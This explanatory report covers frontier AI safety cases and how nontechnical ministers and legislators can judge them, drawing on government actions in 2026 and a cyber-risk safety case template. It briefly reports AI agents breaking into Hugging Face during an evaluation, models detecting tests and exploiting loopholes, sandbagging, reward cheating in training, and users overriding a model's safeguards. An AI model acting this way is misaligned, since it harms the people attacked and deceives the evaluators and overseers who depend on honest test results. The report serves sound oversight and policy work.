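# Making frontier AI safety arguments understandable to nontechnical political decision-makers

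## What is a frontier AI safety argument, and who has to judge it?

A frontier AI safety argument is a reasoned explanation of why one of the most capable AI systems is safe enough to train, use or release. The company that built the system usually writes it, because it has the test results. Until recently the company's managers also decided whether the argument was good enough, but governments have started to make that decision. By July 2026 the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, 2026). Most of the ministers, legislators and delegates who face such decisions cannot check the technical evidence themselves.

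Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same general-purpose system may write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Which systems count as frontier changes with every major release, so the term is hard to write into law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for the computing power used in training. The Australian government, which plans a regulator for frontier AI companies, speaks of "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Piper Alderman, notes that the government has yet to say whether the legal test will depend on computing power,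 capability, revenue or something else. The choice matters to nontechnical officials because they can read a computing figure off a form, but a capability test requires someone to examine the system before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it.

### Four decisions about one system

A government may have to make a decision about the same system at four points, and a safety argument that is good enough at one point can be useless at another.

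Nobody can test a system before its training run begins, so the developer has to argue from what earlier systems could do and from forecasts of how much further the new one will probably go and which safeguards will be ready in time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers sketch the safety argument at this stage, while they can still change the design. Once training is under way, the developer can test partly trained versions, and a government can ask whether the run should continue.

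The laboratory next uses the system internally, often well before any customer sees it. Staff use it for coding and experiments, or test it against difficult targets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) were undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation, with no customers involved, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, an opinion piece from a libertarian think tank, attributes the hack to a loss-of-control incident.

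Customers usually use a released system over the internet while it runs on computers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, narrow access or switch the system off. Anthropic, for instance, said that access to two of its models stopped on 12 June 2026 because of US export restrictions and resumed on 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A government that regrets this kind of release can still stop it, but it cannot undo harm already done.

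When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers acquired in training that determine how it behaves, anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, alter it and pass it on. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference wants dangerous-capability tests before deployment and wants people to remain able to take over, roll back or shut down the system. Once strangers have copies of the weights, the developer can no longer do any of this, and no government can recall the copies. A safety argument for publishing weights therefore has to cover whatever anyone may later do with them, including with tools that don't exist yet.

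### The vocabulary, by way of a bridge

Suppose engineers ask a transport minister to open a new road bridge. Their top-level claim, the statement that everything else supports, is that lorries of up to 40 tonnes can cross safely for the next fifty years. Their evidence comes from pulling steel samples apart in a laboratory, parking loaded lorries on the deck and measuring how far it sagged. Their argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. The deck sagged as far as the calculations predicted, so the calculations are probably sound and the deck should also hold under untested loads.

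That reasoning depends on a key assumption, which the engineers accept without full proof and which would undo the claim if it were wrong. Here, the assumption might be that the river will not wash the ground away from the piers. If a diver finds a hollow beside one pier, that finding is a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt part of the argument, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning.

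Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. If the engineers estimate that a bridge has a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing each year, that figure is a likelihood. Confidence is how much we can trust the evidence and reasoning behind it. The figure deserves a lot of trust if thousands of bridges of the same design have stood for decades. It deserves much less if the deck is made of a material that nobody has used outdoors for more than five years, even if the engineers calculate the same number. A minister who hears only the number cannot tell how much to trust it.

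Weight limits and yearly inspections make the bridge less dangerous, but some risk remains. When the minister signs the opening order, she accepts this residual risk on behalf of everyone who will drive across.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a comparable argument for a frontier AI system. The developer claims that release poses no unacceptable risk because the system lacks the ability to cause serious harm, which is known as an inability argument. The evidence comes mainly from capability evaluations, which test whether the system can do something dangerous. A key assumption is that the developer's safety margin covers a year of improvements in prompts and supporting software. The developer has to write a new argument once actual improvements use up that margin. The sketch is an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that it would be sound for any actual system.

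An AI system's safety is harder to judge than a bridge's. A steel sample breaks at the same load whether or not an engineer is watching. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. There is also no agreed body of theory to rely on. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes strong disagreement among researchers about how likely severe harm is and whether particular safety methods work.

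A safety case is a developer's safety argument set out in a structured form, with evidence attached to each step. Under the British defence standard that AISI quotes, the case must be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid", but the definition doesn't specify who must be able to comprehend it.

### How probable, and how much is too much

Every decision of this kind requires a technical judgment about how probable the harm is and how sure anyone can be of that. It also requires a political judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit.

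The sketch by Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk, for the sake of example, as a chance of one in ten million or more per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Whether a given system stays under that limit is a technical question, but the choice of limit is not, because no experiment could show that one in ten million is right and one in a million wrong. If a hundred systems each stayed just under the limit for ten years, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about one in ten thousand. A government might accept the risk from each system and still reject the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to judge such aggregate risk as an open question.

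Other people would draw the line elsewhere. The News International describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to US lawmakers in October 2026. It would let the government block a model only when there was an imminent threat of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. That threshold is a political judgement too, and the law would bind the company that proposed it. Where governments set no limit, developers set their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it set its risk limit. The reviewers found no evidence that it had asked the public or a regulator what level of risk was acceptable, or had compared its limit with the norms of other industries. They could score only what they found, so private consultation would not have counted.

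A politician without technical training can take responsibility for the political question of who bears a danger, who gains from running it, and what is lost by delay. Elected governments routinely settle such questions for speed limits and flood defences. Bengio and colleagues point to AI's benefits in healthcare, education and research, and they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Voters can reasonably hold a politician responsible for choosing which of these mistakes to risk.

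The decision-maker depends on others to judge the technical question. She cannot rerun the tests and often cannot tell a good test from a bad one, and the people who can tell usually work for the company that wants her approval. Buhl and colleagues add that developers have earlier and fuller information than regulators, and that some of what developers know is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. She therefore needs an independent reviewer, a body outside the developer that checks the argument and reports to her.

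Technical and political judgments overlap in a safety argument. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, so an expert who reports that a system is "safe enough" has already answered part of the political question. The burden of proof is also partly a political choice. By convention, a safety case presumes that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so weak evidence counts against whoever claims the system is safe. A minister can keep the political judgment for herself by asking her experts how likely harm is and how confident they are, then deciding whether the system is safe enough.

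The decision-maker also has to check that she is answering the right question. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) observe that she can fully understand the system and the case for its safety and still go wrong, because she never asked why she was given this decision instead of an alternative. For example, if she is asked whether to release a system or refuse it, she may overlook the option of releasing it to a few hospitals first.

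Politicians can fail in the opposite way, by deciding without stating how much risk they will accept. The Cato Institute, a think tank, accuses the US executive of this, saying it can block a model or force it off the market without fixed thresholds or published reasons. Cato is mainly worried about free expression, but the complaint also applies to safety, because people can't judge whether the evidence met the government's limit if they don't know what the limit was.

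### The people who decide

A minister in a ten-minute briefing can hear roughly 1,300 words. A safety case can be long and highly technical, so she will hear a summary and have to choose whether to approve, delay, restrict or refuse, perhaps on the same day.

Legislators vote on general rules for systems that do not exist yet, so they need to know what kinds of argument a regulator should accept and what "serious risk" should mean, which Piper Alderman lists among the questions Australia has yet to settle. They may also choose who judges individual cases. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a federal judge in Washington would do this at the Commerce Department's request, and a judge is no more likely than a minister to be able to understand a capability evaluation.

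If several states jointly owned an AI laboratory, their delegates on its council might have to approve what it trains or publishes. A similar laboratory is now being set up. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative, which Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents as a pooling of public computing capacity and private investment. It has initial funding of over €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. A consortium of the states is to be the laboratory's shareholder, while the laboratory hires the researchers and chooses the projects, as Libnanews reported in *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*.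 The founders have not yet decided on what terms it will publish its models or their weights.

A delegate to a body like this would be part-owner of the laboratory whose safety argument she has to judge. She would also answer to a government that may have few experts of its own. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. There may be more such delegates in future, since Norway and Finland have proposed an international institution for AI, which the Norwegian prime minister compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

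The officials who brief these people read the developer's documents and the independent reviewer's report, and decide which doubts reach the minister and which stay in an annex. In practice, politicians therefore mostly judge the version of the argument that their officials wrote.

### What counts as understanding the argument

None of these readers needs to be able to repeat the experiments. A workable test is whether, after the briefing, the reader can say four things in her own words:

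- what the developer claims;
- what the claim rests on;
- what would change the conclusion;
- what nobody knows.

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new system and claims that doing so poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A minister understands the argument if she can explain that the claim rests on trials in which the system failed to break into well-defended networks, and on the assumption that the trials brought out everything it could do. She should also know that the conclusion would no longer hold if outsiders got much better results with improved tools, and that no one can yet rule out that the system behaved differently because it was being tested. If she can say only that the experts were satisfied, she understands little of the argument.

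The test applies to the reader because a good document no longer proves much. Barrett and colleagues argue that writing a sound safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that haste and machine-written text have weakened the link. Their standard for a decision-maker is more demanding than the four questions. She should be able to trace the reasoning, explain it, predict how a change would affect it, challenge it, and say how it would need to be revised. They would also have her keep a register of what she does not understand, noting whether her decision depends on each item. The register records her own gaps, which she can close by asking someone, whereas the fourth question concerns gaps that the experts share. She needs to know which kind she is looking at.

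Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company and to the argument of a book on AI catastrophe. They also devised ways to test a decision-maker's understanding, but they have not yet tried these on a real decision-maker. The four questions are a reasonable standard, but they have not been tested either.

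## What do governments receive today, and what have they decided on it?

Governments get most of their information about a frontier system from documents its developer wrote. Four kinds are in regular use. They differ in who may read them and in how openly the developer has to state its doubts, so a minister would find answers to the four questions in different documents.

### Four documents

A developer publishes a system card alongside a new model to report its test results and describe its safeguards. The card is public, and its readers include researchers, journalists and business customers. No law sets its length or layout. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages long. Cards usually open with a short overview, but the body is organized by test, with separate chapters on topics such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Readers have to work out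 for themselves how the results support the decision to release the model.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which it promised every three to six months under a version of its safety policy that took effect in February 2026. Each is meant to explain how the company's models' capabilities, the possible routes to harm and the safeguards fit together, and to judge the overall risk. Of the four documents, this comes nearest to a safety case. The judgement is given in words. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its own models, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". This is a likelihood, so a minister would still have to ask how confident Anthropic is in it.

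The EU's model report has fewer readers and stricter rules on stating uncertainty. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Signatories with the most powerful models send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before putting a model on the market. They must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They must also explain their uncertainties and their assumptions about how people will use the model. The result is close to a list of key assumptions, but its readers are specialist officials, and developers have to publish a summary only if doing so would help to assess or reduce the risk.

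California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may put all this in a system card, and they do not have to say how confident they are or what they have assumed. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. From 2027, that office will give the legislature a yearly report on safety incidents, anonymised and combined across companies. Legislators will learn from it how often things went wrong, but not whether the safety argument for any particular model was sound.

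| Document | Main readers | Length | Plain summary | Stated confidence | Key assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | Can exceed 100 pages | Usually a short overview | Developer's choice | Developer's choice |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The public, sometimes outside reviewers | No limit | Anthropic's choice | No set form | Part of the argument, no set list |
| EU model report | The AI Office | No limit | Published only where it would help with the risk | Must explain uncertainty | Must cover use of the model, and what would undo the justification |
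| SB 53 transparency report | The public | No limit, may sit inside a system card | Must summarise risk assessments | Not required | Not required |

One company can meet the European and Californian duties with one set of procedures. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with both laws, including the duty to report on its models. The procedures apply to models OpenAI has released to outsiders and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. Reports of this kind would be of little help to a government deciding whether a training run should start or continue.

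### A letter to a prime minister

Governments can also commission their own documents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of the institute's tests and is meant to give governments, companies and the public an accessible account of what frontier systems can do. It covers trends across many systems, so a minister could not use it to decide whether to approve a particular model.

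A much shorter document from the same institute had more political effect. In late November 2026 AISI wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had taken office in July with little interest in AI. On 30 November he read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the letter said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, that the evidence suggested this was accelerating, and that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". AISI concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but qualified this with "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports another passage, in which AISI said that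 safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

A lay reader learns a good deal from these passages. The claim is in plain words, and the low confidence is given in the same sentence, so anyone who quotes that sentence in full also quotes the doubt. The reader also learns what is still unknown. The passages are weaker on the other two questions. They base the claim on a trend in how companies work but give no figures for it, and they don't mention any finding that would lead the institute to change its mind. "Could" is also very vague, since it fits a chance of one in a hundred as well as one in two.

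The doubt did not last long. *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the press release 10 Downing Street then issued, quotes Burnham as saying without qualification that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, asked the institute to publish its letter, and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 group of large economies in 2027. None of these steps approved or blocked an AI system. The letter was also not the only cause. A cyberattack had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it took both the attack and the letter to move Burnham.

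### Documents for the training stage

Developers have begun to write safety documents for training, a stage that the public reports mostly miss. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to the scores it receives. This can teach a model to cheat, because a trick that earns a high score is reinforced just as an honest solution is.

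OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that this documentation should ideally meet the standard of a safety case. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

Two weeks earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the company already formulates "explicit safety cases" before frontier reinforcement learning runs that it expects to raise capability significantly, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman concerned about artificial intelligence taking control over humans*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. The three statements are consistent only if "safety case" sometimes means any document that accompanies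 a training run and sometimes means the standard such a document should meet. A minister who hears that a developer has a safety case should find out which meaning applies.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language account by 卜, describes the procedure in OpenAI's September guidelines. The training team writes an argument that must cover how it trains the model to behave as intended, keeps it inside a sealed test environment, and monitors what it does. A colleague from outside the team then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI is to have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone later finds a flaw that could undo the argument, such as a new security hole.

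The dissent report would be very useful to a nontechnical official because someone who understands the system lists ways the safety argument might fail, and the developer replies to each. She could learn a lot from seeing which objections got a weak answer. However, the guidelines let internal oversight bodies and auditors see the documents and don't include government among the readers. The people with vetoes are executives of the company that would pay for any delay. OpenAI tries to offset this by making senior leaders answerable for the safety argument in their performance reviews.

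The guidelines also leave out two of the decisions that matter to governments. They cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's November post extends safety reviews to those later stages, but the reviewers still belong to the company or to the board of the foundation that oversees it.

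In June, OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluations of the most capable models by the US government's AI testing centre, but said the centre should not "approve or block deployments", as quoted in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a commentary on the blog thezvi. By late November, the company wanted shared standards requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Someone must decide whether a developer has met such a standard, and if the government may only recommend, that person will work for a developer or an auditor.

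### The Fable 5 directive

The US government has gone beyond recommendations. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5, which the company had released to the public only days before. The order began the export restrictions that cut off two Anthropic models that month. According to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' commentary, the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Nobody had used export controls, the rules on which goods and technologies may leave a country, to restrict foreign access to a frontier model before.

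Fable 5 was essentially Mythos 5, a more restricted Anthropic model, with safeguards added for public use. Anthropic had shown the government the model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. According to Mondaq, the situation changed when reports emerged of people overriding the safeguards and using the model to generate cybersecurity threats.

Such reports undermine the argument for releasing Fable 5, which depended on the safeguards holding. A government can reasonably act fast on this evidence, since a way around a safeguard spreads quickly once a few people know it. But the order did not match the evidence. If a foreigner could trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, an American could do so just as easily. The department used its power over exports because it had no general power to suspend an unsafe model. Anthropic could not tell US citizens from other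 users, so it switched the model off for everyone, which suited the evidence better than the order did.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had chosen to cooperate instead of going to court, but Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access. Mondaq describes 18 days of work to address the government's concerns, but no published test showing that they had been resolved. Without such a test, a legislator cannot tell whether officials were right to impose the order or right to lift it.

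The reported evidence would not have answered all four questions either. It indicated that the safeguards could fail, but not how much skill the trick required or how much more harm a person could do with Fable 5 than with tools anyone could already download. An official would need to know both to choose between a warning, a restriction and a full shutdown.

### A voluntary assessment with unpublished criteria

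On 2 June, ten days before the directive, the White House had set up a milder procedure by executive order. Developers may give the federal government access to certain advanced models before public release, and officials then have up to 30 days to review them for cyber capabilities and other dangers to national security. The order expressly does not require developers to obtain a licence or approval. It provides for benchmarks to identify which models the procedure covers, but Mondaq found that the government had published none of the procedures, standards or definitions.

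Semafor reports that the White House discussed an assessment framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and does not plan to make the details public. Critics in the column compare this to approving medicines by a secret method. Reed, who wrote the column, defends the government, arguing that it has little to hide yet. In his view, no one can certify that a model is safe, and the procedure mostly gives the government early knowledge of what is coming. He says the government would want to keep some of that knowledge private because it concerns cyber weapons.

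Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass leaked tests, and a detailed result might amount to instructions for an attack. Neither reason applies to the threshold, since a government could publish what kind of result would lead it to ask for a delay without revealing any test questions. If Reed is right that there are no settled criteria, the decision depends on the judgement of whichever officials are involved at the time, and Congress might want to know that too.

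People also dispute how voluntary the procedure is. Mondaq points out that Anthropic received the export order after it had given the government an early look at its model. Officials also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations. A company that fears a 90-minute order has a strong reason to cooperate, even if the executive order describes cooperation as voluntary. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted by thezvi, worries that because the process is classified, it could become a licensing system in all but name. He would prefer a civilian agency to do the testing mostly in the open.

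### Evidence that another government controls

Britain, by contrast, can lose its evidence altogether, because AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) reports that the institute has no statutory power, and that British regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent its release if they think the risk unacceptable.

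Press reports in autumn 2026 revealed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. AISI said in a September letter that, as Anthropic had made clear, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a safety finding prompted the request or its reversal. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has since confirmed that AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added in The Indian Express that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

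The US testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The US government has cut off a frontier model, which the UK government cannot do, yet it spends far less on testing. Most other countries have neither the testers nor the power to cut off a model, so in practice they rely on a larger state's reviewer for independent review.

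Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Officials would learn from these reports that something has already gone wrong, but they would need a safety argument to judge whether it is likely to happen again.

### Two proposals of 18 November

On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, a British society for technology law, developers promised the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. The MPs also heard that each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met that threshold.

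The committee lists ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Britain has no definition of unacceptable harm and no risk thresholds. No law lets officials inspect models, requires independent checks of developers' claims, or requires an independently scrutinised safety assessment before a company deploys a high-risk system. Controls on training, testing and internal use are too weak. Companies do not have to report incidents or near misses, and the state has no power to halt unsafe development. The remaining gaps concern liability, whistleblower protection, and models that cannot be recalled after release.

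To close these gaps, the committee wants a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay, forbid or suspend a system's use. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to substantiate their claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, so developers could not rely indefinitely on an earlier safety argument.

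Ministers decide what risks society should accept because they answer to Parliament, AISI gives them technical evidence, and the regulator enforces the result. The committee adds that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence, and to challenge them. That would rule out something like the White House's unpublished criteria. But none of the ten weaknesses concerns whether a minister could follow the evidence that reached her. With independent verification, she would know that a second group of experts had checked the first group's work, but she might understand the second report no better. After the Hugging Face break-in, a parliamentary committee asked ministers a more useful question in a letter on the UK Parliament website. It asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before deployment,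 and an honest answer would have to include reasons.

California's proposal, which Governor Gavin Newsom published on the same day, relies much more on auditors. Random Lengths News reports that a panel of four experts recommends that the state set baseline standards and that companies undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. The state would license the auditors and could withdraw a licence from one that lacked independence or expertise. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel also wants the state to consider assigning auditors to companies, so that developers no longer pick their own. The reason is that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories they want to keep working with, as Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a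 state Senate hearing.

Officials could also order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, and developers would have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. An auditor's assessment may take weeks and can support a decision about release, but an official considering a shutdown may have only a two-day-old incident report and the company's own account of what happened. She would need to decide in advance what evidence is enough, because there would be no time to commission more.

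The panel considered only catastrophic risk. State law defines this as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, which is close to the figures in Anthropic's draft federal bill. Neither proposal is law yet. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

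## How does a safety case work, and can an outsider follow one?

No document that governments receive today is a full safety case, but a published template gives a good idea of what a minister would see. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a system is too weak to be dangerous in cyberattacks. AISI staff wrote it with researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. The template is for an imaginary system, so it contains no test results, and its writers warn that some of its claims might prove false for a real one.

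### From the top-level claim down to the tests

The top-level claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit on that risk because they think nobody can yet reliably tell whether a frontier system stays within one. They also leave out the system's benefits because they assume someone else, such as a minister, has already weighed them and decided how much risk to accept.

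Cyberattacks are only one danger. To call the system safe overall, the developer would need similar cases for others, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and would have to show that the combined risk is acceptable.

The developer next divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use techniques that security experts already know and see in use, and novel ones, which would use methods nobody has invented yet. Every attack must be one or the other, so this step cannot leave anything out, but the later steps are less certain.

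Nobody can test a system for attacks that nobody has imagined, so the developer argues instead that it would catch such attacks in time. Its evidence is a plan for monitoring both the system and the wider threat, a procedure for revising the safety case when something new turns up, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. The key assumption is that the developer will notice a new kind of attack soon enough and then act. Both parts are open to doubt, because harm may spread faster than the people watching can respond, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product from the market.

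In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, University of York researchers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize the template for placing evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks, with no argument to connect them. A lay reader would feel this gap more than an expert. The monitoring plan may convince her that the developer could react to a novel attack, but nobody has explained why being able to react makes the risk acceptable.

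For conventional attacks, the developer claims that the system gives attackers no "uplift". To support this, it lists specific attacks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks, who looks for security holes in critical infrastructure such as the water supply and tries to exploit them. The system gives uplift if it enables this person to do as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to test at least the easiest attacks that could do unacceptable harm, on the reasoning that a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

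The key assumption is that the developer has chosen the right attacks to test. Some attack methods are state secrets that a company may not know about, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national cybersecurity agencies. The template also measures uplift only by skill. A system that let a thousand beginners attack at once, without making any of them more skilled, would pass. Goemans and colleagues accept that the method needs extending to cover larger and more frequent attacks. They also leave out attacks that an AI system carries out by itself, which seemed speculative in 2024. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not helping a human attacker, so a case about uplift alone would not have covered them.

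The developer cannot test the system on a real water company, so it uses stand-in exercises called capture-the-flag challenges. In each one, the system has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice target. It either finds the string or doesn't, so a computer can mark the results quickly. One set tests whether the system can find security holes, and another tests whether it can exploit them. The developer then compares the system's score with an apprentice's.

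This comparison is useful only if the exercises resemble real attacks and the developer knows how well an apprentice would do. The developer can find out by having people with different levels of skill try the exercises using only internet search, but study volunteers may try less hard than a determined criminal. Commercial pressure may also tempt the developer to choose exercises on which its system does badly. Goemans and colleagues recommend that outsiders check the choice of exercises.

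Suppose, using invented figures, that apprentices solve 18 of 40 exercises on average and the system solves 11 with a tester's help. The developer then reasons from these results back up to its main claim. The system does worse than an apprentice, so it cannot raise a data analyst to an apprentice's level. It also fails the tests for the other attacks on the list, so it gives no uplift for conventional attacks. Because the developer is also watching for novel attacks, it concludes that deployment poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

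The argument depends on 11 being the best the system can do. It might have solved more if the testers had written better instructions, given it tools such as a web browser, or trained it further on worked solutions. A hostile state with a private collection of security holes could train it better than the developer's testers can. If outsiders later get the system to solve 19, the argument fails, so Goemans and colleagues want developers to set the danger mark cautiously low.

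The system might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. That judgment is out of date, since Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. The template also assumes, without offering evidence, that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

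Developers cannot make an inability argument for every system today. Buhl and colleagues expected other arguments to replace it as systems became more capable. A developer can argue that safeguards stop a dangerous system from doing harm (a control argument), that the system could do harm but reliably won't (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have checked it and judged it safe (deference). Anthropic's release of Fable 5, for example, relied on a control argument. A minister reading such a case would find records of attempts to break the safeguards instead of exercise scores. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that none of these three alternatives had well-established methods.

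### Two ways of drawing the argument

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the top-level claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. One of the two common sets of symbols, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), uses only the three elements in its name, the same ones as in the bridge example. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it simpler.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six kinds of box and two kinds of line. "The system gives no uplift" would be a goal, "go through the attacks one by one" would be a strategy, and the table of exercise scores would be a solution, GSN's word for evidence. The other three boxes hold context (such as the definition of a technical non-expert), assumptions, and justifications for choosing one approach over another. One kind of line connects a goal to whatever supports it, and the other connects it to its background. Feakins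 and colleagues use GSN for their own example, in which the top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two dangers beneath it are help with weapons of mass destruction and a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each danger, they list the controls applied during development, at deployment and afterwards.

One clear advantage of GSN for a minister is that assumptions have their own kind of box, so she or her officials can find them without reading everything else. In a CAE diagram such as the template's, an assumption appears as a side-claim among many other claims.

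GSN is well established. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence that three quarters of British military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case by 2014. But Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft, distrusts big diagrams. In a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he described GSN drawings that were yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also cited an article by Tim Kelly, who helped to develop GSN. Kelly argued that colourful linked diagrams can make both their makers and their viewers overconfident, and that nobody can judge an argument by the number of boxes in its diagram.

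There is little evidence about who is right. Buhl and colleagues found that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but few studies had tested whether they are. Such studies are hard because serious accidents are rare and nobody can observe the ones that a good case prevented. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety cases: An impending crisis?* (2021) that the same question remains open for most safety activities.

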